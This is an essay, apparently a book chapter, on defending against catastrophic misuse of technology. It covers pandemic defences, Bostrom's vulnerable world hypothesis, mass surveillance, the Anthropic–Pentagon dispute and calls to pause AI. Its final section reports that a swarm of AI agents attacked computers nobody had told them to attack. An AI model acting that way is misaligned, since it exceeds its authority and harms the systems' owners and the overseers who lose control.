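In his June essay, Amodei called Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic evidence of AI's power and risks, and said biological risks might soon follow. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight, but protecting people from a disease takes longer because researchers and manufacturers have to design, test, make and deliver a vaccine, and the public has to accept it, while the disease keeps spreading.

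When a disease spreads exponentially, even a short delay in responding can greatly increase the number of infections. Suppose 1,000 people are infected when doctors identify a new disease, and the number doubles every four days. A hundred days allows 25 doublings, which would multiply the number by 33 million, so the disease would run out of people to infect long before then. If precautions lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only five doublings in the same period, and 32,000 people would be infected. Slowing the spread can therefore help more than any plausible speed-up in vaccine development.

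Scientists reported Omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, in November 2021. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the share of Americans with antibodies from a past infection rose from 34% in December to 58% in February. Even if a vaccine designed for Omicron had been ready in 100 days, it would have arrived after most of that wave.

### Delay, detect and defend

Kevin Esvelt, who led the test of DNA suppliers, set out a plan for this problem in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). To delay the day when many people could cause a pandemic on their own, he proposed universal DNA screening, a treaty banning experiments that test which viruses could cause pandemics, and compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents. He wanted to use the time gained to work on detecting any new pathogen early and stopping nearly all infections without waiting for a vaccine.

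Ordinary tests look for known diseases, so they may miss an engineered one. Esvelt favours sequencing all the genetic material in samples from sewage or travellers and looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common. This is especially important for a disease that spreads widely before it makes people seriously ill, as HIV did, because hospitals give no early warning. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw, Sunil and Esvelt, 2023) calls the spread of such a disease a "stealth" pandemic.

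If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak at a hundredth of the size it would otherwise have reached gives about 27 more days to respond. But genetic material from a new virus makes up a tiny part of sewage, so finding it while few people are infected takes a great deal of sequencing. Researchers have run pilot projects, and the United States has tested volunteers at airports and wastewater from aircraft, but mostly for pathogens it already knew about. Early detection also helps only if officials believe the alarm and have a response ready.

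Protective equipment is the most mature of these defences. Under the protection factor US workplace regulators assign, a half-face respirator that fits well should keep out at least 90% of airborne particles. Reusable rubber models can protect a worker for months with occasional new filters. Gopal and colleagues worry about a "wildfire" pandemic, so fast and deadly that people who run power stations and deliver food refuse to go to work. Enough good respirators for those workers could keep society functioning during an outbreak of any airborne pathogen.

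The obstacle is a lack of preparation. In March 2020, US health officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that a severe pandemic would require. Respirators also fail if they fit badly or people take them off to eat, and few workers can wear one at home with their families. Esvelt therefore wants governments to develop equipment comfortable enough to wear for long periods and distribute it before an emergency.

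Far-ultraviolet light could protect people from airborne pathogens even when they are not wearing protective equipment. Ordinary germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, but light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres barely penetrates the outer layer of dead skin cells. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie and colleagues released bacteria into a room and switched on five lamps. The lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4%. Achieving the same reduction with ventilation would have required another 184 complete changes of air an hour.

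That experiment measured bacteria in a test chamber, not infections among people, who can also infect each other in close conversation and at home. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs, and researchers have less evidence about decades of exposure than about short periods. Far-ultraviolet light is promising enough to justify large trials, but few buildings have the lamps, and nobody can yet count on them to stop a pandemic.

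These measures do not have to be perfect. If each infected person would normally infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Two independent measures that each halved transmission would reduce the number infected by each person from three to 0.75. Respirators and lamps, unlike vaccines, do not have to match a particular virus, so an attacker would gain much less by releasing several viruses at once.

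Vaccines remain important because people cannot take precautions indefinitely. Britain authorized the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to reduce this to 100 days. Designing a vaccine is already fast, so most of the time saved has to come from trials, manufacturing and approval. Amodei notes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and suggests that reform could help biodefence as well as ordinary medicine.

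Readiness can also decline. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than any other type. The department said the technology's risks outweighed its benefits for respiratory viruses, but many vaccine scientists disputed this.

### Favouring defensive technologies

If the balance differs so much between technologies, people might make the world safer by choosing which ones to develop first. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom called this "differential technological development". He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually, so the idea does not require anyone to stop progress. For example, a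 civilization is safer if it has good vaccines before it has cheap virus synthesis.

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) distinguishes several ways to reduce a technology's risk. Developers can make it safer, build a defence against it, or replace it with a less dangerous substitute. One such substitute would be a vaccine research method that never requires a live pathogen.

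Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put more weight on acceleration in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive", though he also links it with decentralization and democracy. He wants inventors and funders to focus on tools that make defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, early detection of disease, secure software and better ways to check information. He argues that free and open societies do better where defence is easy, because people then have less need for a powerful ruler to protect them.

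Buterin's proposal is decentralized, unlike Project Glasswing, in which one company decides who gets the strongest tool. Decentralization makes protection less dependent on any single institution but makes coordination harder. A respirator works for whoever owns one, but a vaccine campaign or a worldwide alarm system needs large organizations. Defensive research is also hard to fund, whoever runs it, because a company that prevents a pandemic cannot charge most of the people it saves.

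### When defensive tools help attackers

The main difficulty with all these proposals is deciding what counts as defensive. A program that finds software flaws for a developer can also find them for a thief. Even a published repair can help attackers, as happened with Firefox. Scientists who study dangerous viruses to design vaccines may discover which ones would make the best weapons.

Protection can also make attack more attractive. The risk of infection may deter a terrorist from releasing a pathogen, but it would matter less to a state that had secretly vaccinated its soldiers. Sharing vaccines widely is therefore safer than letting one government keep them to itself, because a defence that everyone has does not create this temptation.

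Developers can sometimes give customers a model's useful results without giving them access to its dangerous abilities. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced products that let customers receive a security alert or a suggested repair without instructing the model directly. This goes further than vetting users, because even an approved customer cannot simply ask for a working attack. But attackers can also use a detailed list of flaws, so the arrangement still depends on customers scanning only their own code, and anyone can copy open-source code and present it as their own.

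Some defensive tools are far more useful to attackers than others. A respirator, a germicidal lamp or a program that installs updates automatically offers an attacker very little, while a vulnerability scanner or a laboratory that collects new viruses offers a lot. A tool's usefulness to attackers is a better guide to funding than its inventor's intentions, and it favours tools that block many kinds of attack over research that first has to discover how each attack would work. Some of that research is still worth doing, since nobody can repair an unknown flaw, but it is safest when the people who find a danger can also remove it quickly.

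### What makes a field defensible

The cases differ in how fast harm spreads, how fast repairs reach everyone and whether a single failure is fatal. Skill at discovery helps defenders only if at least one of these factors is also in their favour.

| Field | How fast harm spreads | How fast repairs reach everyone | Is one failure fatal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and other software that updates itself | Minutes to days | Days to weeks | Rarely, since owners can usually restore their systems |
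| Old equipment and neglected software | Minutes to days | Years, or never | Usually not, but hospitals and power grids are exceptions |
| Encryption | Immediately, once a key is broken | Quickly for new messages, never for recorded ones | For the secrets involved, yes |
| Contagious disease | Days to weeks | Months to years for vaccines, much faster for equipment already in place | Potentially, for millions of people |

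Defenders of software have so far been able to lose often and recover. If they stop 99% of attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred serious attempts will succeed. A company with good backups can recover from a successful attack in a costly week, but if the attacks were pathogens that could each end civilization, the same success rate would probably mean extinction.

Defenders therefore most need protection that works before anyone has identified the attack when the threat is biological. Clean air and stockpiled respirators would change two of the three features, because they slow the spread and are already in place when it begins. Both use existing technology, so whether they are ready before an attack depends mainly on whether governments and building owners pay for them in time.

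## Would survival require mass surveillance and world government?

If restrictions on access fail and defences are not ready, the only way left to prevent a catastrophic attack is to catch the attacker beforehand. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that some future technologies might make this necessary. Doing it reliably would take far more policing and far stronger international authority than the world has now.

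### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot un-invent a technology once they have drawn it.

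Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Physicists learned this only after Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

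In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could ban glass and confiscate batteries, but people would hide some of them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed before governments enforce the bans with informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and the fighting stops only when nobody can build a bomb any more. Any society that rebuilt would then be threatened by the same knowledge.

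### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, continued technological progress will at some point give people abilities that are almost bound to bring civilizational devastation, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three features:

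- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

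Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. He set the threshold well below extinction because disasters of this size would already justify drastic measures. Even if the hypothesis is true, humanity could therefore still reach the singularity after a terrible setback.

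He divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups, once mass destruction becomes too easy | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, mainly states, with strong incentives to use a destructive ability | A "safe first strike", where whichever side launches first survives | Global governance |
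| Type-2b | Very many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons | A "worse global warming" of 15 or 20°C | Global governance |
| Type-0 | Nobody on purpose, because the technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before anyone uses it |

Type-1, the one that concerns misuse by individuals, covers technologies that make moderate harm extremely easy to cause or extreme harm moderately easy to cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in that time that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

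Whether the hypothesis is true he calls "an open question", though he considers it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four possible responses

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them before they act, or establish effective global governance. He doubts that either of the first two would be enough.

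Stopping technology altogether would mean stopping inventive activity almost everywhere. He considers that unrealistic and, if permanent, an existential catastrophe in itself. He thinks it makes more sense to give up a few especially dangerous lines of research and to develop protective technologies first. But both measures mainly delay the danger if attackers would still have the advantage once every technology had matured.

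Changing motives might also help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. To see why, suppose a thousand people are willing to use a new weapon, but nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilization. Halving the willing people to 500 saves civilization only if the weapon needs between 500 and 1,000 of them. If the possibilities are spread evenly over powers of ten, so that the number needed is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, the chance of that is about 10%. With a million willing people and six such ranges, it is about 5%.

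In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving the number of willing people halves the yearly hazard. The two results differ because Bostrom assumes a weapon so easy to use that devastation is nearly certain to begin with. If attempts are rare and difficult, reducing the number of willing people helps much more than he suggests.

He also dismisses deterrence as a complete answer, since some attackers would not care about being caught. That leaves policing and global governance.

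### A camera around every neck

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", a deliberately Orwellian name, to illustrate what extremely effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station reviews the recording and can question the wearer through the tag, or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse. Wearers may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own.

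He did not estimate the cost of building such a system, but he pointed out that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For today's 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

The work of checking false alarms would be manageable. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, officers would have about 22 million recordings to review each day. At five minutes per recording, this would take about 235,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The harm to innocent people is a bigger problem. If one false alarm in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, police would arrest 820,000 innocent people a year.

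Bostrom argues that the hypothesis is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he acknowledges weighty reasons against doing so and does not judge which side is stronger overall.

### Does devastation follow from varied motives?

Bostrom relies on the law of large numbers. If each person has some small chance of wanting mass destruction, a large enough population will contain people who want it. In one scenario, he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. But only those who also have the means are dangerous. If a weapon requires a skill that a million people have, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to use it, the expected number of attackers is one, with a 37% chance of none. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and there are too few known cases to check it.

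Varied motives therefore make devastation extremely likely only if a technology is both very destructive and very easy to use. History is weak evidence about whether anyone will invent such a technology. If people have made a thousand inventions that could have been black balls, and none of them was, the chance per invention is probably below 0.3%. But even a 0.1% chance would make it 63% likely that the next thousand such inventions include at least one black ball.

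The hypothesis also has no time frame. A black ball that turns up "at some point" might be a thousand years away, and a threat that distant would be a poor reason to make everyone wear a camera now.

Better protection can sometimes make stronger policing unnecessary. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford protection that keeps the damage within bounds. If clean indoor air and good respirators could stop any airborne pathogen, an easily made one would no longer be a black ball, even if policing stayed as it is.

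### How reliable would policing have to be?

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, police stop 99% of them, and any attempt that gets through ends civilization. On average, one would get through every ten years, so civilization would have a 13% chance of surviving 20 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 50. To give it a 90% chance of surviving 50 years, police could miss only about one attempt in 4,700.

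| Attempts a year | Chance of surviving 50 years if police stop 99% | Misses allowed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every ten years | 95% | 1 in 48 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 470,000 |

Ordinary police work might be enough for the first row. Only something like the Panopticon could possibly meet the standard in the last, so the case for universal monitoring depends on attempts becoming common. They would also have to be likely to succeed. If there were ten attempts a year, police stopped 99% of them, and only one in a thousand of the rest ended civilization, the chance of surviving 50 years would be 99.5%. Monitoring would also discourage some attempts, though not those by people who expect to die.

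These figures depend on each failure being independent. But a plotter who found a way to fool the tags could publish it, and then many attempts might succeed at once. The officers and engineers who ran the system would also know its blind spots, and one of them might be an attacker.

### Would it take a world government?

A single uncooperative country could defeat the policing done by all the others. Suppose again that there are ten attempts a year, and that every country stops all attempts on its territory except for one country, which has 4% of the world's people (roughly the share of the United States) and refuses to monitor them. If plotters are equally common everywhere, one attempt gets through every two and a half years on average, and the chance of surviving a decade is under 2%. Plotters could also move to that country. This is why Bostrom thinks some Type-1 dangers would require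 global governance as well as policing. He compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates.

The idea that science makes world government necessary goes back much further. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, writes that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell favoured strong control from above in the early nuclear age. Russell wanted one government with a monopoly on military force, which he saw as the foundation for economic equality and individual freedom.

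Bostrom's argument requires less than a full world government. A global authority would have to settle only the disputes that would be devastating if left unresolved, and could let states disagree about everything else. It would not need to be fully legitimate, since a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency would meet the hypothesis's requirement. That is a good reason not to treat the hypothesis as a complete guide to politics.

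States have a mixed record of solving such problems voluntarily. Under the Montreal Protocol, they phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But they have never agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, on which Bostrom calculates they have spent well over $10 trillion. Negotiations can last decades, while a black ball might give only days of warning.

Amodei proposes a looser arrangement in his June essay, a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate the testing of AI models and help one another track terrorists who tried to make biological weapons with AI. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries could join later if they met the same standards. Such a coalition has no central government for a tyrant to capture, but it does not solve the problem of countries that refuse to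 join.

### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

Responding to an early draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making anything like "easy nukes" more likely. He warned against relying too heavily on governance to deal with extreme scenarios and asked that its advantages and disadvantages be weighed carefully.

Bostrom can reply that his hypothesis does not need a trend, because a single black ball is enough and might arrive without a series of ever darker grey ones. This is logically sound, but a trend would be the best evidence he could have, and without one there is little reason to think the black ball is near. Recent evidence for a trend is mixed. AI has quickly made it easier to find ways into computer systems, but the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gained little from it.

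David Manheim made a different objection in a 2020 paper, "The Fragile World Hypothesis". He argued that as societies become more complex and interdependent, they may become so fragile that a combination of failures brings them down, even without a black ball or a murderer. He presented this as a possible kind of vulnerable world, but monitoring people would do little to prevent it. Spare capacity, local stocks and simpler systems would do more. A worldwide monitoring network could even add to the fragility, because its failure would affect everybody.

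Fragility matters for misuse too, because an attacker can use a less powerful weapon against a society that is already close to breaking. But Manheim's claim is also a hypothesis, and complex economies often recover from shocks by finding substitutes for what they have lost.

### Could tyranny become permanent?

A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would, like extinction, be an existential catastrophe under the stricter version of Bostrom's hypothesis, which includes any permanent blighting of humanity's future. Monitoring is then worthwhile only if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose the coming century carries a 10% chance of extinction, and universal monitoring would cut this to 1% but bring a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. The combined risk would fall from 10% to about 6%. If the chance of tyranny were 10%, the combined risk would rise to about 11%.

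In his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning behind the difference is persuasive. People who live under a dictatorship can compare it with other countries, flee to them or hope for their help, and a world government would remove those options.

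A monitoring system would also have to resist capture for as long as it operated. If a tyrant had a 0.1% chance of taking it over each year, the chance of a takeover within a thousand years would be 63%.

Bostrom replies that a well-designed system, started in calm times, might reduce the danger of tyranny if it kept governments from building a worse one in a crisis. This is plausible, since the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The destruction of a whole city would presumably provoke much more. Because a full system would take years to build, Bostrom also considers having one ready but mostly switched off. A tyrant could then put it to use as quickly as the police could, and he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to turn the key.

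Vinge expected monitoring to spread even without a catastrophe. In his interview with Reason, he saw an "implacable government interest" in building controls into information technology. Writers' unions, Hollywood and various moral campaigners shared that interest because each wanted people to behave in a particular way. He thought governments would find it very hard to block the singularity but might pervert it. He also thought their power was limited, because a modern economy needs millions of creative people who at least feel free. He suggested that this illusion of freedom might have to become more like real freedom than anything earlier societies had achieved. That limit would weaken if AI did the creative work, because rulers would need those people less.

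### What AI changes

Mass surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants for some 16 million people. AI can now do much of the listening and reading. By a common estimate, a person speaks about 16,000 words a day, or nearly 8 million tokens a year. At ten cents per million tokens, a price that cheap models had reached by 2025, a model could read a transcript of one person's speech for a year for less than a dollar, and of everyone's in the United States for under $300 million. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra, and analysing continuous video would cost far more.

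In his June essay, Amodei warns that AI could infer the innermost details of every citizen's life from information already widely available. It could also let a ruler act without other people's cooperation, because a fully automated army of drones could obey an unlawful order that professionally trained soldiers might object to. He therefore wants courts or a legal review panel to be able to switch such weapons off, and would ban their domestic use. He also thinks anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

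He was blunter in his January essay, writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments because they control the data centres and the most capable models, and could influence huge numbers of users. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he considers domestic mass surveillance entirely illegitimate and would support new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, against it, but he accepts using the same tools against foreign autocracies. His own company's models run in classified networks through Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track migrants, according to the same article.

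Amodei fears a biological attack that could kill millions, but he rejects mass surveillance, which Bostrom thinks would give the most general protection against one. His two positions are consistent if less intrusive measures are good enough. If the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, civilization would remain exposed under an absolute ban on mass surveillance.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

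In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides how the military may use AI. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

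The government had used two separate laws, and courts ruled differently on the designation made under each. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that in August a California court struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it, and so could influence software the military relied on.

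Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

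The dispute does not establish that the Pentagon planned to monitor Americans. Two days after that filing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave other reasons for the designation, complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But a promise to obey the law does not prevent surveillance that the law allows. Amodei notes that agencies can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, a loophole he wants Congress to close.

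A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the government can punish the company or buy from a competitor. The judges' worry about a supplier with influence over military software would also apply to surveillance, because a company that could secretly alter a state's monitoring system would have power that voters never gave it.

### Watching materials and laboratories instead of everyone

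Universal monitoring is necessary only if the ingredients of an attack are everywhere, like the glass and batteries in "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs rare material, and making a virus still takes equipment, skill and usually made-to-order DNA. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures. Governments could track key materials and equipment, monitor scientists in certain laboratories, check staff backgrounds and make it easier to report a suspicious colleague. A few closely watched companies could supply DNA to people who would otherwise buy their own synthesis machines.

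Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people could build a pandemic virus. Overseeing only them would affect far fewer people than the Panopticon and, at $10,000 each, would cost $300 million a year, less than a three-thousandth as much. Some of the oversight could be as simple as requiring two people to be present in a laboratory. That rule would have prevented the long hours Bruce Ivins spent alone in his laboratory at night, which formed part of the FBI's case against him. If AI greatly increased the number of capable people, watching equipment and supplies would make more sense than watching the people.

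Sundaram objects that Bostrom treats control from above as the main alternative to leaving science alone, even though training, professional norms and funding rules also steer research. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms voluntarily postponed some experiments until a conference at Asilomar, California, could agree on guidelines. As far as anyone can tell, all of them complied. Norms like these can keep honest scientists from making a dangerous discovery, but cannot stop a murderer from using one that already exists. The Asilomar conference left biological warfare off its agenda.

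Some monitoring can also be designed to protect privacy. Sequencing sewage can reveal a new pathogen without identifying anyone who carries it. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to found, compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted list of hazards, so it can flag a dangerous order without exposing customers' harmless designs. Bostrom describes a more general approach called "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a system can operate, and officials see only the information they need. In one version, software sends an anonymous recording of suspicious behaviour to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the police learn who is in it only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation.

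Partial measures would not be enough against a discovery like "easy nukes", which needs no laboratory or unusual supplies. The privacy protections work only while the parties who must consent remain independent, and a government powerful enough to monitor everyone might be powerful enough to replace those parties.

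## Would it be safer to stop, slow down or press on?

A civilization would not need universal monitoring if nobody invented the weapon that made it necessary. Some writers therefore want researchers to abandon the most dangerous work, and others want them to slow down. Some economists reply that delay is also dangerous, because people already have weapons that could ruin civilization and each extra year gives somebody another chance to use them.

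### Joy's case for relinquishment

Relinquishment means choosing not to develop a technology, or not to pursue certain knowledge, because of the danger. Joy settled on it after rejecting shields as an alternative. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had followed the American missile-defence plan of the 1980s, thought local defences might, at vast expense, let through "only" a few percent of nuclear missiles, but he called a defence of the whole country nonsense. Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the living world, and Joy objected that it might attack the living world instead. Joy also expected shields against engineered organisms to come too late, or to have side effects as dangerous as the attacks.

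That was too sweeping, since respirators and clean indoor air have no such side effects. But his positive argument doesn't depend on it. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for any other country. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but others, including terrorists, can then copy them easily, so a country that develops them does its enemies' research for them. International bans on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

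The precedent also shows how relinquishment can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy accepted that compliance would be hard to check, especially when the forbidden work resembled legitimate work. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, including of commercial laboratories, and wanted scientists to be willing to report their colleagues. A year after his article appeared, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, partly to protect companies' secrets.

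Joy wanted people to decide early because projects become harder to stop once they are under way. Many physicists joined the effort to build the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first, but the work continued after Germany surrendered.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who thought these dangers impossible, but in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he disagreed with Joy about the remedy. He argued that abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology would drive the work underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. It would also mean telling millions of people with cancer that nobody would develop the treatments they needed. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress on every front.

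The argument about underground work is much stronger for some technologies than for others. A small biology laboratory is easier to hide than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading AI model.

Kurzweil took some comfort from the fact that computer viruses had not destroyed the networks they infected. He estimated their damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the networks' benefit. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this strengthened his case, because people would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat. The comparison leaves out the fact that people could not recover from an attack that ends civilization, as they can from a computer virus.

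Kurzweil did support narrow bans. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Under another proposal, a self-copying machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. Kurzweil noted that this is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own instructions. He and Joy agreed that technology should continue to advance, and differed mainly over how broad the exceptions should be.

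A narrow ban is most practical when the dangerous product is distinct and few people want it for anything else. Mirror bacteria, which scientists warned against making in 2024, meet both conditions because biologists can study most of life without creating them. A narrow ban is less practical for advanced AI, because removing a model's skill at hacking may also remove much of its skill at programming.

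Von Neumann opposed bans on technology in the 1950s. He called prohibition "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age" and thought people would have to adapt as they went along. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which quotes this remark, argues that even if he was right, delaying dangerous technologies by several years relative to protective ones could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

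### Pauses and the problem of rivals

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every laboratory to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. In October 2025 the institute organized a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A pause defined only by its length is useful if somebody does the safety work in the meantime, while a ban that depends on conditions could last indefinitely if they were never met.

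In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company stopped, others would continue. If all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology has great economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. He saw room only for a slight slowdown, which democracies could risk if they first denied their rivals chips.

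Critics replied that Amodei was applying a double standard. In the same essay, he had warned against treating a neat theory about incentives as proof that AI would turn on its makers. The claim that governments can't cooperate is also a prediction based on incentives, and nobody has seriously tried to negotiate such an agreement. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to the essay, asked whether China might stop if it saw evidence of danger, which Amodei did not yet have. Others pointed out that training is expensive and hard to hide, so inspectors could watch data centres and chip factories.

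Inspection would become less effective over time, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed. Suppose that each year methods become three times as efficient and developers use four and a half times as much computation. If an agreement froze the amount of computation but could not stop methods from improving, and nobody cheated, progress that would have taken five years would take nearly twelve, which is a long delay but far from a permanent stop.

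By September, Amodei had changed his emphasis, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help set the pace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

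Amodei urged a slowdown in AI development because models were increasingly helping to build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had told it to attack, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). Both reasons concern control of AI more than misuse. But in a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developers' safeguards and tests, which also take time to get right. He rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

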